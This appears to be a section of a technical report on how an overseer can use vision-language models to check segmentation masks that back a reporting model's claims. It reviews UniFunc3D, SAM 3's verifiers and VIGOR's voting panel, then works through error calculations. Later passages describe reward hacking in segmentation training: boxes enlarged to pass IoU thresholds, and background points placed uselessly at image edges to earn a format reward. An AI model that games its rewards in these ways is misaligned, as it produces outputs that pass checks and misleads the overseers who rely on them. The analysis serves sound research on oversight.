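A vision-language model can answer a yes-or-no question about an overlay, such as "Does the coloured region show only an insulator?" Unlike a CLIP-style classifier, it doesn't need a list of labels. A program can also get a probability by comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

The value of such a check depends on what the model is asked and on what happens after it rejects a mask. Three projects provide measurements. UniFunc3D uses the same model to point and to check, Meta trained specialized verifiers on human verdicts to build SAM 3, and VIGOR takes a vote among three models.

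### One model that points and checks

UniFunc3D, which finds the part of a room that a command refers to, is the closest match to the insulator chain. Lin and Xu use Qwen3-VL as both reporting model and checker. In each of four rounds, the model looks at 64 small frames spread over the video, names the part, picks a frame and gives a point. Each round uses frames from slightly different moments. The program then takes the neighbouring frames of each picked frame at full resolution (a "temporal window") and asks the model for a point in each one. SAM 3 turns each of these points into a mask.

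The program asks the vision-language model "Does the RED highlighted region show ONLY" the named part. If that part is a knob, a mask of the knob should pass and a mask of the whole drawer should fail. The program discards every mask that gets a "no", projects the others onto a 3D scan of the room, and keeps only the parts of the scan that enough masks cover. This vote between camera views also removes stray masks, so any benefit from the checker is in addition to the vote's.

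Lin and Xu tested the system on 30 rooms from SceneFun3D, a set of scanned interiors, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The table shows AP50 and AR50 in percent. AP50 is the average precision when a region counts as correct only if its IoU with the reference is at least 0.5, and AR50 is the average recall at the same threshold.

| Rounds | Temporal window | AP50, no check | AP50, check | AR50, no check | AR50, check |
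|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 15.06 | 17.53 | 40.90 | 41.80 |
| 2 | No | 15.51 | 12.58 | 39.33 | 40.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 21.12 | 22.02 | 46.97 | 46.29 |
| 4 | No | 15.96 | 19.33 | 41.57 | 44.94 |
| 4 | Yes | 21.35 | 23.82 | 46.74 | 46.07 |

In the full system (the last row), the check adds about 2.5 points of AP50 and hardly changes recall. Either the checker rejects few good masks, or masks from other frames replace the good ones it rejects.

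The check's effect seems to depend more on the number of masks than on whether they come from neighbouring frames. With two rounds and no window, the check lowers AP50 by almost 3 points, but with four rounds and no window, it adds 3.4 points, more than it does with the window. Lin and Xu instead attribute the loss at two rounds to too few candidate frames, and argue that the temporal window is what makes the check effective.

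These differences are small. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/445, so the test probably had 445 tasks. If so, the check gains 11 tasks in the full system and loses 13 with two rounds and no window. Chance could explain part of either result. Adding the temporal window, so that the system looked at more frames, helped more than checking did. It raised AP50 by 5.4 points with four rounds and no check.

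The choice of segmenter made almost no difference. Replacing SAM 3 with the original SAM lowered AP50 from 23.82 to 23.56. This is a little surprising, because the original SAM is about eight points worse from a single click on Meta's own benchmark. The check and the vote between views may compensate for the weaker segmenter, since both remove masks that are too large.

An overseer with a single photograph has one point and one mask, so there is no other mask to use if the checker rejects it. Lin and Xu's benchmark can't show whether the check would help in that situation. Every task in it has a target, so rejecting the only mask could never raise the score, whereas for the overseer, rejecting a false claim is a success. The overseer needs to know how often the checker accepts good masks and how often it accepts bad ones. AP50 and AR50 describe the final region after all the filtering, so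 the overseer can't work out either rate from them.

They do show that acceptance is a weak guarantee. In the full system, roughly three quarters of the final regions still fail the 0.5 threshold, even though the program built them only from masks the model had accepted. Some of these failures may come from the projection onto the scan rather than from the masks.

### A question that leaves out the task

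The prompt for the check includes the part's name but not the command. Suppose the command is to open the top left drawer of the cabinet with the TV on top, and the model gives the part's name as "knob". A mask of any knob in the room would then pass. The checker can catch a mask of the whole drawer, but it can't detect a mask of the wrong knob.

Lin and Xu's examples fit this. For the drawer under the TV, the system without the check selected the whole drawer, while the full system reached an IoU of 0.52. In another room, the system without the check found the right knob but included pieces of the cabinet's bottom corner, for an IoU of 0.06. With the check, the IoU was 0.48. But when Lin and Xu kept the check and removed either the temporal window or the repeated rounds, the system still missed the target or settled on the wrong knob.

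The reporting model also supplies the name of the part. If it gives "drawer" when the command calls for the knob, a mask of the drawer matches that name perfectly, even though it covers the wrong part.

In the insulator case, a checker asked "Does the red region show only an insulator?" would answer yes for any of the six insulators in the photograph, so the overseer's program also has to ask about the crack. But if the question states the full claim, the checker may answer yes because of the wording rather than the image. A reasonable compromise is to ask first what the region shows, without mentioning the claim, and then whether any damage is visible in it.

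Lin and Xu list parts that cover less than 0.1 percent of the image among this system's limitations. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, that threshold is 12,000 pixels. Even a whole insulator of 10,000 pixels would fall below it, and the crack in the insulator would be far smaller.

### Verifiers trained on human verdicts

Meta's researchers needed far more masks to train SAM 3 than people could inspect. *SAM 3* describes how human annotators first judged masks for 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, and the researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, on those judgments. They trained a shared model on over 200 million examples, then specialised it into two verifiers using about 10 million high-quality human annotations. To handle small objects, they changed the visual input to the verifiers.

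The two verifiers divide the work in the same way the human annotators did. The mask verifier checks individual masks, and the exhaustivity verifier checks whether any instance is missing.

The mask verifier receives a wide view that marks the object with a box and a close-up that shows the mask. The close-up makes small objects visible. The wide view shows the object in its original colours, so the verifier can't mistake the overlay's colour for the object's. For a crack, the two views would show the checker both the fine detail and the surrounding insulator, which a single crop cannot do well. They would also help in checking a claim about rust, which a red overlay could hide or imitate.

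To measure accuracy, the researchers used items that several people had judged. They treated one person's answer as the human prediction and the majority answer among the others as the truth. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Task and domain | Human | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mask quality, phrases with attributes | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Mask quality, food and drink | 76.8 | 79.4 |
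| Mask quality, common concepts | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| Mask quality, average | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Exhaustivity, common concepts | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| Exhaustivity, average | 81.8 | 81.1 |

The verifiers match people, but that is a modest standard because people agree with the majority on mask quality only about three times in four. Some of this disagreement must come from the task, which offers five possible answers and often involves a vague phrase. The averages also combine wrongful acceptances with wrongful rejections, which have very different consequences for an overseer.

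In a new domain, the mask verifier usually did as well as people without any examples from that domain, while the exhaustivity verifier needed a few thousand to do so. This is encouraging for an electricity company with few labelled photographs. However, the accuracy test covered domains such as food, sports equipment and crowded scenes, which are quite different from hairline cracks.

### Most of the gain came from a check without masks

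The researchers also measured what the verifiers add to the finished SAM 3. They used SA-Co/Gold, a benchmark in which the model gets a phrase and must return every matching object, or nothing if there is none. The score is

cgF₁ = 100 × F × M

where F, from 0 to 1, measures how well the masks match the reference on images that contain the thing. M is the correlation between predicted and actual presence described earlier. For SAM 3 alone, F is 0.659 and M is 0.82, which gives 54.0.

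They first replaced SAM 3's presence score with one from the exhaustivity verifier. They showed the verifier the image and the phrase with no boxes, as if SAM 3 had found nothing, and asked whether anything was missing:

presence score = 1 − p(nothing is missing | no boxes)

If the verifier gives a probability of 0.1 that an empty result is complete, the presence score is 0.9. This change raised the benchmark score to 61.2, and removing the masks that the mask verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. Humans score 72.8, so the two verifiers together close 8.3 points of the 18.8-point gap between SAM 3 and humans.

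| Domain | SAM 3 | With presence check | With both checks | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images (MetaCLIP) | 46.9 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Photographs (SA-1B) | 53.8 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 64.3 |
| Crowded scenes | 60.3 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 70.4 |
| Food and drink | 56.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 78.3 |
| Sports equipment | 63.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| Attributes | 54.2 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Common concepts | 42.9 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 71.6 |

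Most of the larger gain, 7.2 of the 8.3 points, came from a verifier that checked only whether the named thing was anywhere in the image, without using a mask. This gain was largest for phrases with attributes, where the correlation for presence rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Checking individual masks added at most 2.3 points in any domain and slightly lowered the score in two. This may be because SAM 3 learned from masks that earlier versions of the verifier had accepted and so already avoids many of the errors the verifier can detect.

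An overseer could easily misread a gain like this one. Asking a second model whether the photograph contains a cracked insulator may well catch many false claims, but the answer would be the same wherever the reporting model had pointed. It therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims from the start of this report, that the photograph shows a cracked insulator. If a pipeline uses both checks, it should give the overseer a separate verdict from each.

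Checking individual masks seems more useful for cleaning a large collection. In another experiment, the researchers excluded food and drink from the training data for SAM 3 and the verifiers, then had SAM 3 generate masks of food as new training data. Training on the unfiltered masks improved SAM 3 only somewhat. Training on masks that had passed both verifiers worked nearly as well as training on data that people had checked and corrected, and the difference disappeared as the amount of data grew.

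This held only when the mix included high-quality data from other domains. Without that data, the automatically checked data fell further behind, mainly because it lacked masks for some objects, and a verifier can reject bad masks but can't add missing ones.

Meta's data pipeline handles this by sending incomplete results to a person, who adds or repairs masks. With the AI verifiers, the average human time per image-phrase pair fell from 50 to 23 seconds. The proportional saving was largest for phrases that named something absent, where the time fell from 30 to 6 seconds. For phrases that named something present, it fell from 207 to 152 seconds, and people still did most of the work. An overseer who cannot see the photograph could similarly send rejected claims to an inspector who can.

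### A checker that can prompt again

A model can also respond to a rejected mask by trying again. SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, so it can't handle a request such as "the insulator closest to the broken branch" directly. In SAM 3 Agent, a vision-language model reads the request and writes a noun phrase for SAM 3. It then inspects the masks SAM 3 returns and tries other phrases until it accepts the result.

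*SAM 3* reports results for four models in this role, all with the same segmenter and instructions. ReasonSeg contains requests that need some reasoning and is scored by mean IoU per image. OmniLabel contains free-form descriptions and is scored by average precision.

| Model that prompts and inspects | ReasonSeg, test | OmniLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.0 | 36.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1 | 32.8 |
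| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 45.3 |
| Best earlier system | 61.3 | 36.5 |

The choice of model changes the ReasonSeg score by 11 points. The same model writes the phrases and inspects the masks, so it's unclear from these scores which skill makes the difference. The models' ranking also depends on the test. Llama 4 Maverick beats the small Qwen model on ReasonSeg but loses to it on OmniLabel.

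Prompting again after rejecting a mask is sensible for someone who wants a mask of the right object, but it can hide from an overseer that the reporting model pointed at the wrong one. Treating a box as an exemplar can cause the same problem. If the reporting model points at the wrong insulator, a checker that may prompt again could ask SAM 3 for all the insulators, find the crack in another one and accept the claim.

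The overseer's program can avoid this by counting only the first mask, which is made from the reporting model's own prompt. Later attempts are still useful for diagnosis. If a new prompt finds the crack somewhere else, the reporting model was probably right that the photograph shows a crack but wrong about where it is.

### A panel of three models

VIGOR's panel can choose only among masks that already exist. Existing datasets supplied 18,038 of the masks for VIGOR's 1,000 photographs, and Chen and colleagues generated another 13,395 with their own pipeline.

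A panel of three moderate-sized models, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, reviews the proposed regions for each concept that needs a mask. Each model receives the original photograph and five overlays, lettered A to E, with the proposed regions outlined in cyan. The letters hide which tool made each proposal. Each model chooses one letter or rejects all five, and the pipeline keeps a mask only if at least two models choose it.

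The instructions tell the models to judge whether the highlighted region supports the concept, and not to reward a proposal just because the concept is probably true of the image. An overseer's checker needs the same instruction, since a mask of the sky should fail as evidence of a cracked insulator even if there is one elsewhere in the photograph.

The models' instructions are to reject masks aggressively, but also to prefer the best reasonable match over rejecting everything. This combination may suit a dataset that tolerates coarse masks. An overseer should probably remove the second instruction, because it encourages the checker to accept at least one mask.

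Three people rated 500 of the panel's results on a five-point scale. Of their ratings, 82.6 percent were positive, 4.7 percent neutral and 12.7 percent negative. Objects and their parts had the highest share of positive ratings, at 84.9 percent, while colours, textures and scenes each had around 79 or 80 percent.

When the reviewers disagreed with the panel, 55.8 percent of the cases were wrongful rejections and 44.2 percent were wrongful acceptances. Chen and colleagues see this as the intended effect of a conservative vote, but the imbalance is slight. To judge how far to trust an accepted mask, the overseer needs the precision rather than these shares. Depending on the reviewer, 80, 83 or 91 percent of the accepted masks were correct. The panel accepted 79 to 87 percent of the masks that the reviewers considered correct.

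The reviewers are also an imperfect standard. When Chen and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive or negative, the reviewers agreed with one another 77.8 percent of the time. The figures for scenes, such as one reviewer's precision estimate of 69 percent, are especially uncertain because the sample contained only 34 scene annotations.

### Low agreement within the panel

The three models often chose differently. Over 35,748 decisions, Qwen and InternVL made the same choice 32.1 percent of the time, Qwen and GLM 44.5 percent, and InternVL and GLM 27.4 percent. All three agreed 18.3 percent of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If the models had picked at random from the six options, any two would have agreed 16.7 percent of the time and all three 2.8 percent, so the observed agreement is above chance but low.

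The share of decisions in which at least two models agreed follows from these numbers. Adding the three pairs counts each unanimous decision three times, so two of those counts have to come off:

32.1 + 44.5 + 27.4 − 2 × 18.3 = 67.4 percent

In the remaining third, all three models gave different answers and the pipeline kept nothing.

This probably makes the models look less consistent than they would be when judging a single mask. Two segmenters often propose nearly the same outline of an object. If one model picks B and another picks the almost identical C, this counts as a disagreement, even though both models would have accepted either mask. Agreement on a yes-or-no question would likely be higher, partly because two random answers agree half the time.

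A vote helps most when the models make different mistakes, so low agreement is not necessarily bad. If each of three checkers wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad masks, and their errors are independent, a majority accepts only 10.4 percent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they all make the same errors, the rate stays at 20 percent. VIGOR's agreement rates don't show which case is closer, because they don't separate right choices from wrong ones. The human reviewers graded the panel's joint decisions, so their grades don't measure how much the vote improved on a single model.

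### What each checker's "yes" means

The checkers answered different questions, so an acceptance means something different in each system.

| Checker | What it sees | What it judges | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Xu | One red overlay | Whether the region shows only the named part | Masks from other frames remain |
| *SAM 3*, mask verifier | A wide view and a close-up | Whether the mask fits the phrase and is well drawn | The mask is gone, and a person may add a new one |
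| *SAM 3*, presence check | The image without masks | Whether the named thing is in the image | All masks for the phrase score lower |
| *SAM 3*, Agent | The returned masks | Whether they satisfy the request | The model writes a new phrase |
| Chen and colleagues | Five overlays | Which region best supports the concept, if any | The concept gets no new mask |

None of these methods checks exactly what the overseer needs to know. Lin and Xu's check would confirm that the region is an insulator and leaves out the tower. The mask verifier could be given the phrase "cracked insulator", but nobody has shown that it can tell a crack from a shadow. VIGOR's panel compares multiple proposals, but the overseer has only one.

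The benefits in these projects were clearest when rejecting one mask still left many others, as with UniFunc3D's many frames or SAM 3's training data. For a single claim, the benefit depends on how accurate the checker is and what share of the masks are good to begin with. Suppose a checker accepts 80 percent of good masks and rejects 80 percent of bad ones, which is roughly the accuracy in these studies.

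| Good masks among 1,000 | Good masks accepted | Bad masks accepted | Accepted masks that are good | Rejected masks that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 720 | 20 | 97% | 69% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |

When the reporting model is reliable, the checker's acceptances are nearly always right, but more than two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. When the reporting model is unreliable, a rejection is much more likely to be right and an acceptance is less likely to be. The same verdict should therefore lead to different actions depending on the reporting model's error rate, and an overseer who doesn't know that rate can't tell how much weight to give the verdict.

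Splitting the check into narrower questions makes each verdict clearer, but requiring a "yes" to every question rejects more true claims. If the program asks separately whether the region is a single insulator and whether it is cracked, and the checker answers each correctly 80 percent of the time, a true claim passes both only 64 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. The program can instead report the two answers separately. From a "yes" on the insulator and a "no" on the crack, the overseer would still learn that the point landed on the right kind of object and that an inspector should look for the damage.

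## What an accepted mask says about the model

The overseer wants to know whether the reporting model located the object, but the checker judges a region that the segmenter drew. The segmenter can outline the wrong extent from a correct point, or return a good mask from an incorrect one. An accepted mask is therefore evidence about the reporting model and the segmenter together, and is reliable evidence about the reporting model only insofar as both cases are rare.

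### An illustrative calculation

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose the overseer receives 1,000 claims, each about an object that really is in its photograph.

- The reporting model's location is right for 80 percent of the claims.
- A right location gives an adequate mask 85 percent of the time. Otherwise the mask covers too much or too little of the right object.
- The segmenter repairs 30 percent of the wrong locations and returns a mask of the right object. The other wrong locations give a mask of a wrong object.
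- The checker accepts 95 percent of adequate or repaired masks, 30 percent of inadequate masks of the right object, and 10 percent of masks of a wrong object.

The 800 right locations give 680 adequate masks (800 × 0.85) and 120 inadequate ones. The 200 wrong locations give 60 repaired masks (200 × 0.3) and 140 masks of a wrong object. Multiplying the number of masks in each group by the checker's acceptance rate gives the last two columns.

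| Location | Mask | Claims | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Adequate | 680 | 646 | 34 |
| Right | Inadequate | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| Wrong | Repaired | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong object | 140 | 14 | 126 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 753 | 247 |

The location is right in 682 (646 + 36) of the 753 acceptances, or 91 percent. It is also right in 118 (34 + 84) of the 247 rejections, or 48 percent. A rejection therefore lowers the probability that a location is right from 80 percent to 48 percent, which leaves it about as likely to be right as wrong.

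With perfect conversion and no repair, the checker would accept 760 of the 800 right locations and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The location would be right in 97 percent of acceptances (760 of 780) and 18 percent of rejections (40 of 220).

Acceptance is a less reliable sign of a right location mainly because the segmenter repairs some wrong ones. If it never repaired a wrong location but still drew 15 percent of the right ones badly, 97 percent of acceptances would again concern a right location. Rejection is a less reliable sign of a wrong location mainly because the segmenter draws bad masks for some right ones. If it drew every right location well but still repaired 30 percent of the wrong ones, the share of rejections that concern a right location would fall from 48 to 24 percent.

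A better checker would barely help. One that accepted every adequate or repaired mask and rejected all the others would accept 740 masks, 680 of them from right locations, which is 92 percent instead of 91. Of the masks it rejected, 46 percent would come from right locations, instead of 48 percent. The checker still relies on the segmenter in this sense, because even perfect judgment of a mask can't recover what changed when the point or box was converted into it.

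The strength of an acceptance as evidence is the rate at which the chain accepts right locations divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the ratio is 682/800 divided by 71/200, or 2.4. With perfect conversion and no repair, it would be 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5. The difference matters more when the reporting model is less reliable. If only half its locations were right, an acceptance would raise the probability that a location is right to 71 percent, compared with 90 percent under perfect conversion and no repair.

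Whether a repaired mask counts as an error depends on what the overseer wants to know. Of the 753 accepted masks, 739 (98 percent) show the right object. That may be good enough for deciding whether to send a repair crew, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to rely on the reporting model's locations in future is 91 percent.

The example also assumes that the object exists, but some reporting models give a location even when it doesn't. In *GenSeg-R1*, Hegde, Chacko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 358 requests that matched nothing in the image, such as a request for a person in a blue shirt when the shirt is red. Two earlier systems, Seg-Zero and Seg-R1, produced a mask for every one of these requests. A model that Hegde and colleagues trained on such cases declined 295 of the 358, and wrongly declined only 3 of 642 requests whose target was present. If the overseer's 1,000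 claims came with another 200 about absent objects, and the reporting model always gave a location, the checker would accept about 20 of the resulting masks, and the share of acceptances with a right location would drop to 88 percent.

No experiment described here directly tests whether an overseer who has only the verdict makes better decisions with it. Hegde and colleagues score masks against reference masks, and the people who rated VIGOR's masks could see the photographs. The calculation therefore shows how errors would combine, not how often they occur in practice.

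### When the checker shares the reporting model's mistakes

The calculation assumes that the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong-object masks, whatever caused the reporting model to choose the wrong object. This assumption is doubtful when the same model both points and checks, as in UniFunc3D. A model that mistakes a shadow for a crack in the photograph may well repeat the mistake when it checks the overlay.

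Suppose the checker accepts 50 percent of wrong-object masks instead of 10 percent. It then accepts 70 of the 140, and the share of acceptances with a right location falls from 91 to 84 percent. If it accepts 81 percent of wrong-object masks, the share is 80 percent, the same as before any check, so acceptance provides no evidence about location. The overseer might not notice the weaker checker, because it raises the chain's overall acceptance rate. Accepting 50 percent of wrong-object masks raises that rate from 75 percent in the original example to 81 percent, which could look like an improvement in the reporting model.

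Using two different models doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. If both were trained on photographs with rust streaks labeled as cracks, both may mistake a rust streak for a crack. The reporting model also tends to make mistakes on things that look like cracks to a vision model. A checker that rejects 90 percent of randomly chosen wrong masks, many of them sky or steel, may therefore reject far fewer of the wrong masks that come from the reporting model's points and boxes.

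Some training methods could make a model's mistakes more consistent. *DR²Seg* (2026) trains a vision-language model for segmentation with rewards that come from the model itself, so it needs no outside judge. The paper notes that earlier work on language models used signals such as the model's confidence or its own verification of a solution. If the model is confidently wrong in the same way each time, a reward based on these signals will not correct it, and a later check by the same model probably won't either.

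### VIGOR's defence of its panel

Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their panel of three models decides which new masks enter VIGOR, which then grades vision-language models, including some from the same families as the panel. They argue that this isn't directly circular because the panel only accepts or rejects masks that other tools proposed, and doesn't generate the maps that the benchmark grades. They add that a mask needs two of the three votes, which limits the influence of any one model family.

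Besides the shared model families, InternVL3.5-8B is both a panel member and one of the 26 models graded. GLM-4.6V-Flash votes on masks and also helps propose them, because one of the proposal tools averages its attention maps with those of two other models. Even with the tools' names hidden, GLM could favour regions that resemble its own attention maps.

The published agreement rates give some support to the voting argument. Qwen and GLM agreed without InternVL in 26.2 percent of decisions (44.5 − 18.3), so about 39 percent of the majority decisions (26.2 / 67.4) did not depend on InternVL's vote. Also, more than half of VIGOR's masks came from existing datasets and never went through the panel.

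The benchmark scores offer another way to check whether the panel chose masks that suited InternVL3.5-8B. VIGOR mainly scores attention maps, which show how strongly a model internally links a word to each part of the image. It uses average precision (AP), which is 100 percent if every pixel inside the mask ranks above every pixel outside it. InternVL3.5-8B has the second-highest AP, 30.6 percent. If the panel had chosen masks that suited this model, it should keep some advantage when Chen and colleagues map the same models with GradCAM, a gradient-based method. No advantage remains with GradCAM. InternVL3.5-8B scores 16.3 percent, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B leads with 19.9 percent.

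The attention maps used as proposals are more of a concern. The panel chose them more often for primitive concepts, such as colours, than for objects. If other attention maps can match these masks more easily, models should do unusually well on primitive concepts when VIGOR grades their attention. In the published results, 25 of 26 models have a higher AP on primitive concepts than on objects with attention maps, compared with only 5 of 23 with GradCAM and 10 of 26 with a third method, LogitLens.

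This pattern is consistent with biased masks, but it could also arise because attention follows colours and edges better than the other two methods do. The panel's independence from the graded models isn't enough to rule out bias, because the proposal tools can introduce a similar dependence.

Neither of VIGOR's two arguments applies easily to the insulator chain. The overseer's checker judges a mask made from the reporting model's own point, so the mask isn't an independent proposal, and with only one checker there is no vote. A shared mistake only shifts a few scores in a benchmark, but here it would lead the overseer to accept a false claim.

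### Systems that leave no point to check

So far the reporting model has given coordinates that anyone can read, but some models pass a special token to a mask decoder instead of coordinates. LISA, an early and influential example, prompts a decoder such as SAM's with the token's hidden state, a long vector of numbers inside the model.

The vector carries information about the target, but the overseer can't plot it on the photograph. If the mask shows the right insulator, the overseer can't tell from the output whether the language model located it precisely or the decoder compensated for a vague description. The illustrative calculation counts those two cases separately, as right locations and repaired ones.

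Accounts differ on whether these systems train the decoder. *Saliency-R1* (2025) describes it as frozen, while Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) state in *Seg-Zero* that the design needs a lot of data to fine-tune both the language model and the decoder. If the two are trained together, the vector may be usable only with that decoder. The overseer then couldn't give it to another segmenter for comparison, and would have to treat the whole system as one reporting model that outputs masks.

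*SAMTok* (2026) also removes the coordinates, but it does so by representing each mask with two words from a special vocabulary. A person still can't read a location from these words. During reinforcement learning, a program compares the predicted mask words with those in the reference answer, so calculating the reward doesn't require SAM or a separate conversion step. The reward is the number of correct masks divided by the number of predicted or reference masks, whichever is larger. If the model predicts three masks, and two of them match the only two in the reference, it earns 2/3.

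### Rewards for locations and rewards for masks

Reinforcement learning can train a model to give better coordinates while keeping them readable. In the method that most of these systems use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same request, often eight. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ and compares it with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The model therefore learns whatever raises the reward, and systems differ in whether that is an accurate location or a good final mask.

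An early system, *AlignSAM* (2024), trained an agent to choose points for SAM. A point on the target earned +1 and any other point earned −1, so the reward depended only on the point's location.

Liu and colleagues also reward their model for location. The model writes a box and two points, and its training images are 840 pixels wide. A box earns 1 if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5, and another 1 if the distance between their coordinates is under 10 pixels. The points earn 1 if they lie inside the box and are within 100 pixels of the reference points. SAM 2 turns the coordinates into a mask after training, but it isn't used to compute the reward.

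Poor evidence can still pass these rules. A point can be inside the box and 100 pixels from its reference, about 12 percent of the image's width, without being on the object. For a diagonal insulator string, such a point could be on the sky. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, reports that models can exploit overlap rewards by making boxes larger. A box that contains the whole reference box and has 1.9 times its area has an IoU of 0.53, enough to pass the 0.5 threshold. A box that large would usually fail the 10-pixel rule in *Seg-Zero*.

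Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAM-R1*, argue that keeping the segmenter out of the reward increases the risk of this kind of exploitation, because the model gets no feedback on the pixels. They run SAM 2 during training and base the main reward on the mask's IoU with the reference mask:

| Mask IoU | Reward |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 4 |
| Above 0.70, up to 0.80 | 3 |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.70 | 2 |
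| 0.50 or below | 0 |

The model also gets a reward for writing its box and point in the right format, but not for placing them accurately. If SAM 2 produces a good mask from a wrong location, the model therefore gets the same reward as if the location had been right.

The benefit for mask quality was small. SAM-R1's mean IoU on the ReasonSeg test set was 60.2 percent, compared with 58.3 for Seg-Zero. Without Huang and colleagues' two changes to the GRPO algorithm, SAM-R1 scored 57.8, so the mask reward alone may not explain the gain. But SAM-R1 was trained on a third as many examples as Seg-Zero (3,000 versus 9,000).

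Hegde and colleagues built both kinds of model. Two versions of GenSeg-R1 are trained with rewards for box and point accuracy, much like Seg-Zero. A third, GenSeg-R1-G, adds a reward for the IoU of SAM 2's mask but keeps the location rewards, so an inaccurate box still lowers the total reward. Later systems extend reinforcement learning to other settings, as Xu, Guo and colleagues' *VideoSeg-R1* does for video.

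### Prompts that suit the segmenter

A reward based on the final mask can be higher for a less accurate box. Suppose a tight box around an insulator gives a mask with an IoU of 0.79, and a box that is a few pixels too wide gives 0.81. In SAM-R1's scheme, the tight box gets a reward of 3 and the wider one 4. If a group of eight answers contains four of each, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantage A is −1 for the tight box and +1 for the wider one. Training then makes the wider box more likely. The location rewards in *Seg-Zero* would probably be the same for both boxes, so training would not favour either.

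Moskalenko and colleagues' search for the best plausible boxes shows roughly how much a better choice of box can improve IoU. On ADE20K, the best boxes beat tight ones by 5.9 points of IoU for the largest version of SAM 2.1, about twice the average gain over all models and datasets. A reporting model would probably gain less, because it can't run this search on each image and would have to learn a way of choosing boxes that works on new images.

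Hegde and colleagues see this adaptation as an advantage. They argue that a model trained only on box overlap may produce boxes that are close to the reference but poorly placed for SAM 2's decoder, and that including SAM 2 in the reward avoids this. That is reasonable if the goal is good masks, but it means the coordinates partly serve to control SAM 2, so the overseer can rely on them less as a report of where the model found the object.

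Their results don't show whether it happened. GenSeg-R1-G produced slightly better masks than the smaller location-trained version on one benchmark (76.7 percent mean IoU compared with 75.6) and worse ones on ReasonSeg (65.9 compared with 68.4). It also used different training data, and the published box scores don't include it. The scores for other models are more suggestive. The table gives mean IoU in percent on the same 2,573 requests, with the same version of SAM 2.

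| Model | Masks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| GenSeg-R1-8B | 73.8 | 80.3 |
| GenSeg-R1-4B | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| Seg-R1-7B | 70.1 | 74.5 |

*Seg-R1* (You and Wu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write points and boxes that guide SAM 2, and reports that the model learned to generate high-quality prompts by itself. The model's boxes are 5.5 points worse than Seg-Zero's, but its masks are only 1.4 points worse. Its boxes are also 5.2 points worse than VisionReasoner's, though its masks are slightly better. We would expect these scores if the prompts suited SAM 2 better than they fit the object.

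But there are other explanations. Seg-R1 was trained on images of camouflaged and finely detailed objects, while Seg-Zero was trained on the same kind of request as the test. Seg-R1's points may also compensate for its loose boxes. And better masks can come with worse boxes even without a mask reward. In the first two rows, GenSeg-R1-8B has better masks but worse boxes than the 4B version, although both were trained with location rewards alone. A fair test would train one model twice on the same data, once with each reward, and compare the accuracy of the boxes.

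Huang and colleagues provide clearer evidence that rewards can produce meaningless coordinates, though their reward was for format. They wanted their model to give both foreground and background points, so they rewarded it for including both. The model began to include background points but put them at the edges of the image, where they did nothing to separate the target from its neighbours. When they gave the reward only for points inside the box, the model put all its points on the target, including those labelled as background, and they dropped the reward.

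Training with SAM 2 in the loop doesn't remove conversion errors either. In one of SAM-R1's failures, the model was asked for the hood of a car and its written reasoning correctly identified the open hood, but the final mask covered the whole car. In another, the reasoning mentioned several fire extinguishers, but the mask covered only one of the two. A checker would be right to reject these masks, but the rejections would misrepresent the understanding the model stated in its reasoning.

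An accepted mask could become weaker evidence to the overseer that the location is right, even as the masks improve. In the illustrative calculation, training on a mask reward might raise the share of right locations with adequate masks from 85 to 90 percent and the share of wrong locations that are repaired from 30 to 50 percent, while the reporting model still locates 80 percent of objects correctly. The checker would then accept 813 claims instead of 753, but only 87 percent of the accepted claims would concern a right location, down from 91 percent.

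*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists external verifiers such as SAM 2 among the remedies for reward hacking because they can validate a model's steps. This works best when the verifier is independent of the model's training. If the reporting model learned from SAM 2's masks, an overseer who uses SAM 2 to check it is testing the model on what it learned to produce.

The same applies to the checker if its verdicts become a training reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained vision-language models with deliberately imperfect rewards and found that unreliable visual verification can be actively harmful. Larger models and rewards that take the answer into account helped, but neither seemed to be enough alone. The study used another vision-language model to decide which answers were really valid, so its rates of reward hacking may reflect that model's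 biases.

### Locating the evidence and using it

Even if the reporting model located the insulator correctly and the segmenter changed nothing, the model might not have used the insulator to reach its answer. VIGOR tries to measure whether it did by examining the model's internals instead of asking it for a box.

Chen and colleagues give each model a photograph and a caption that mentions the annotated concepts. They use the same caption for every model, so a model can't improve its score by mentioning only easy things. For each concept's word, they extract a map of the model's attention to the image and compare it with the annotated region. AP measures how well the whole map fits the region. Pointing accuracy measures how often the pixel with the most attention lies inside the region.

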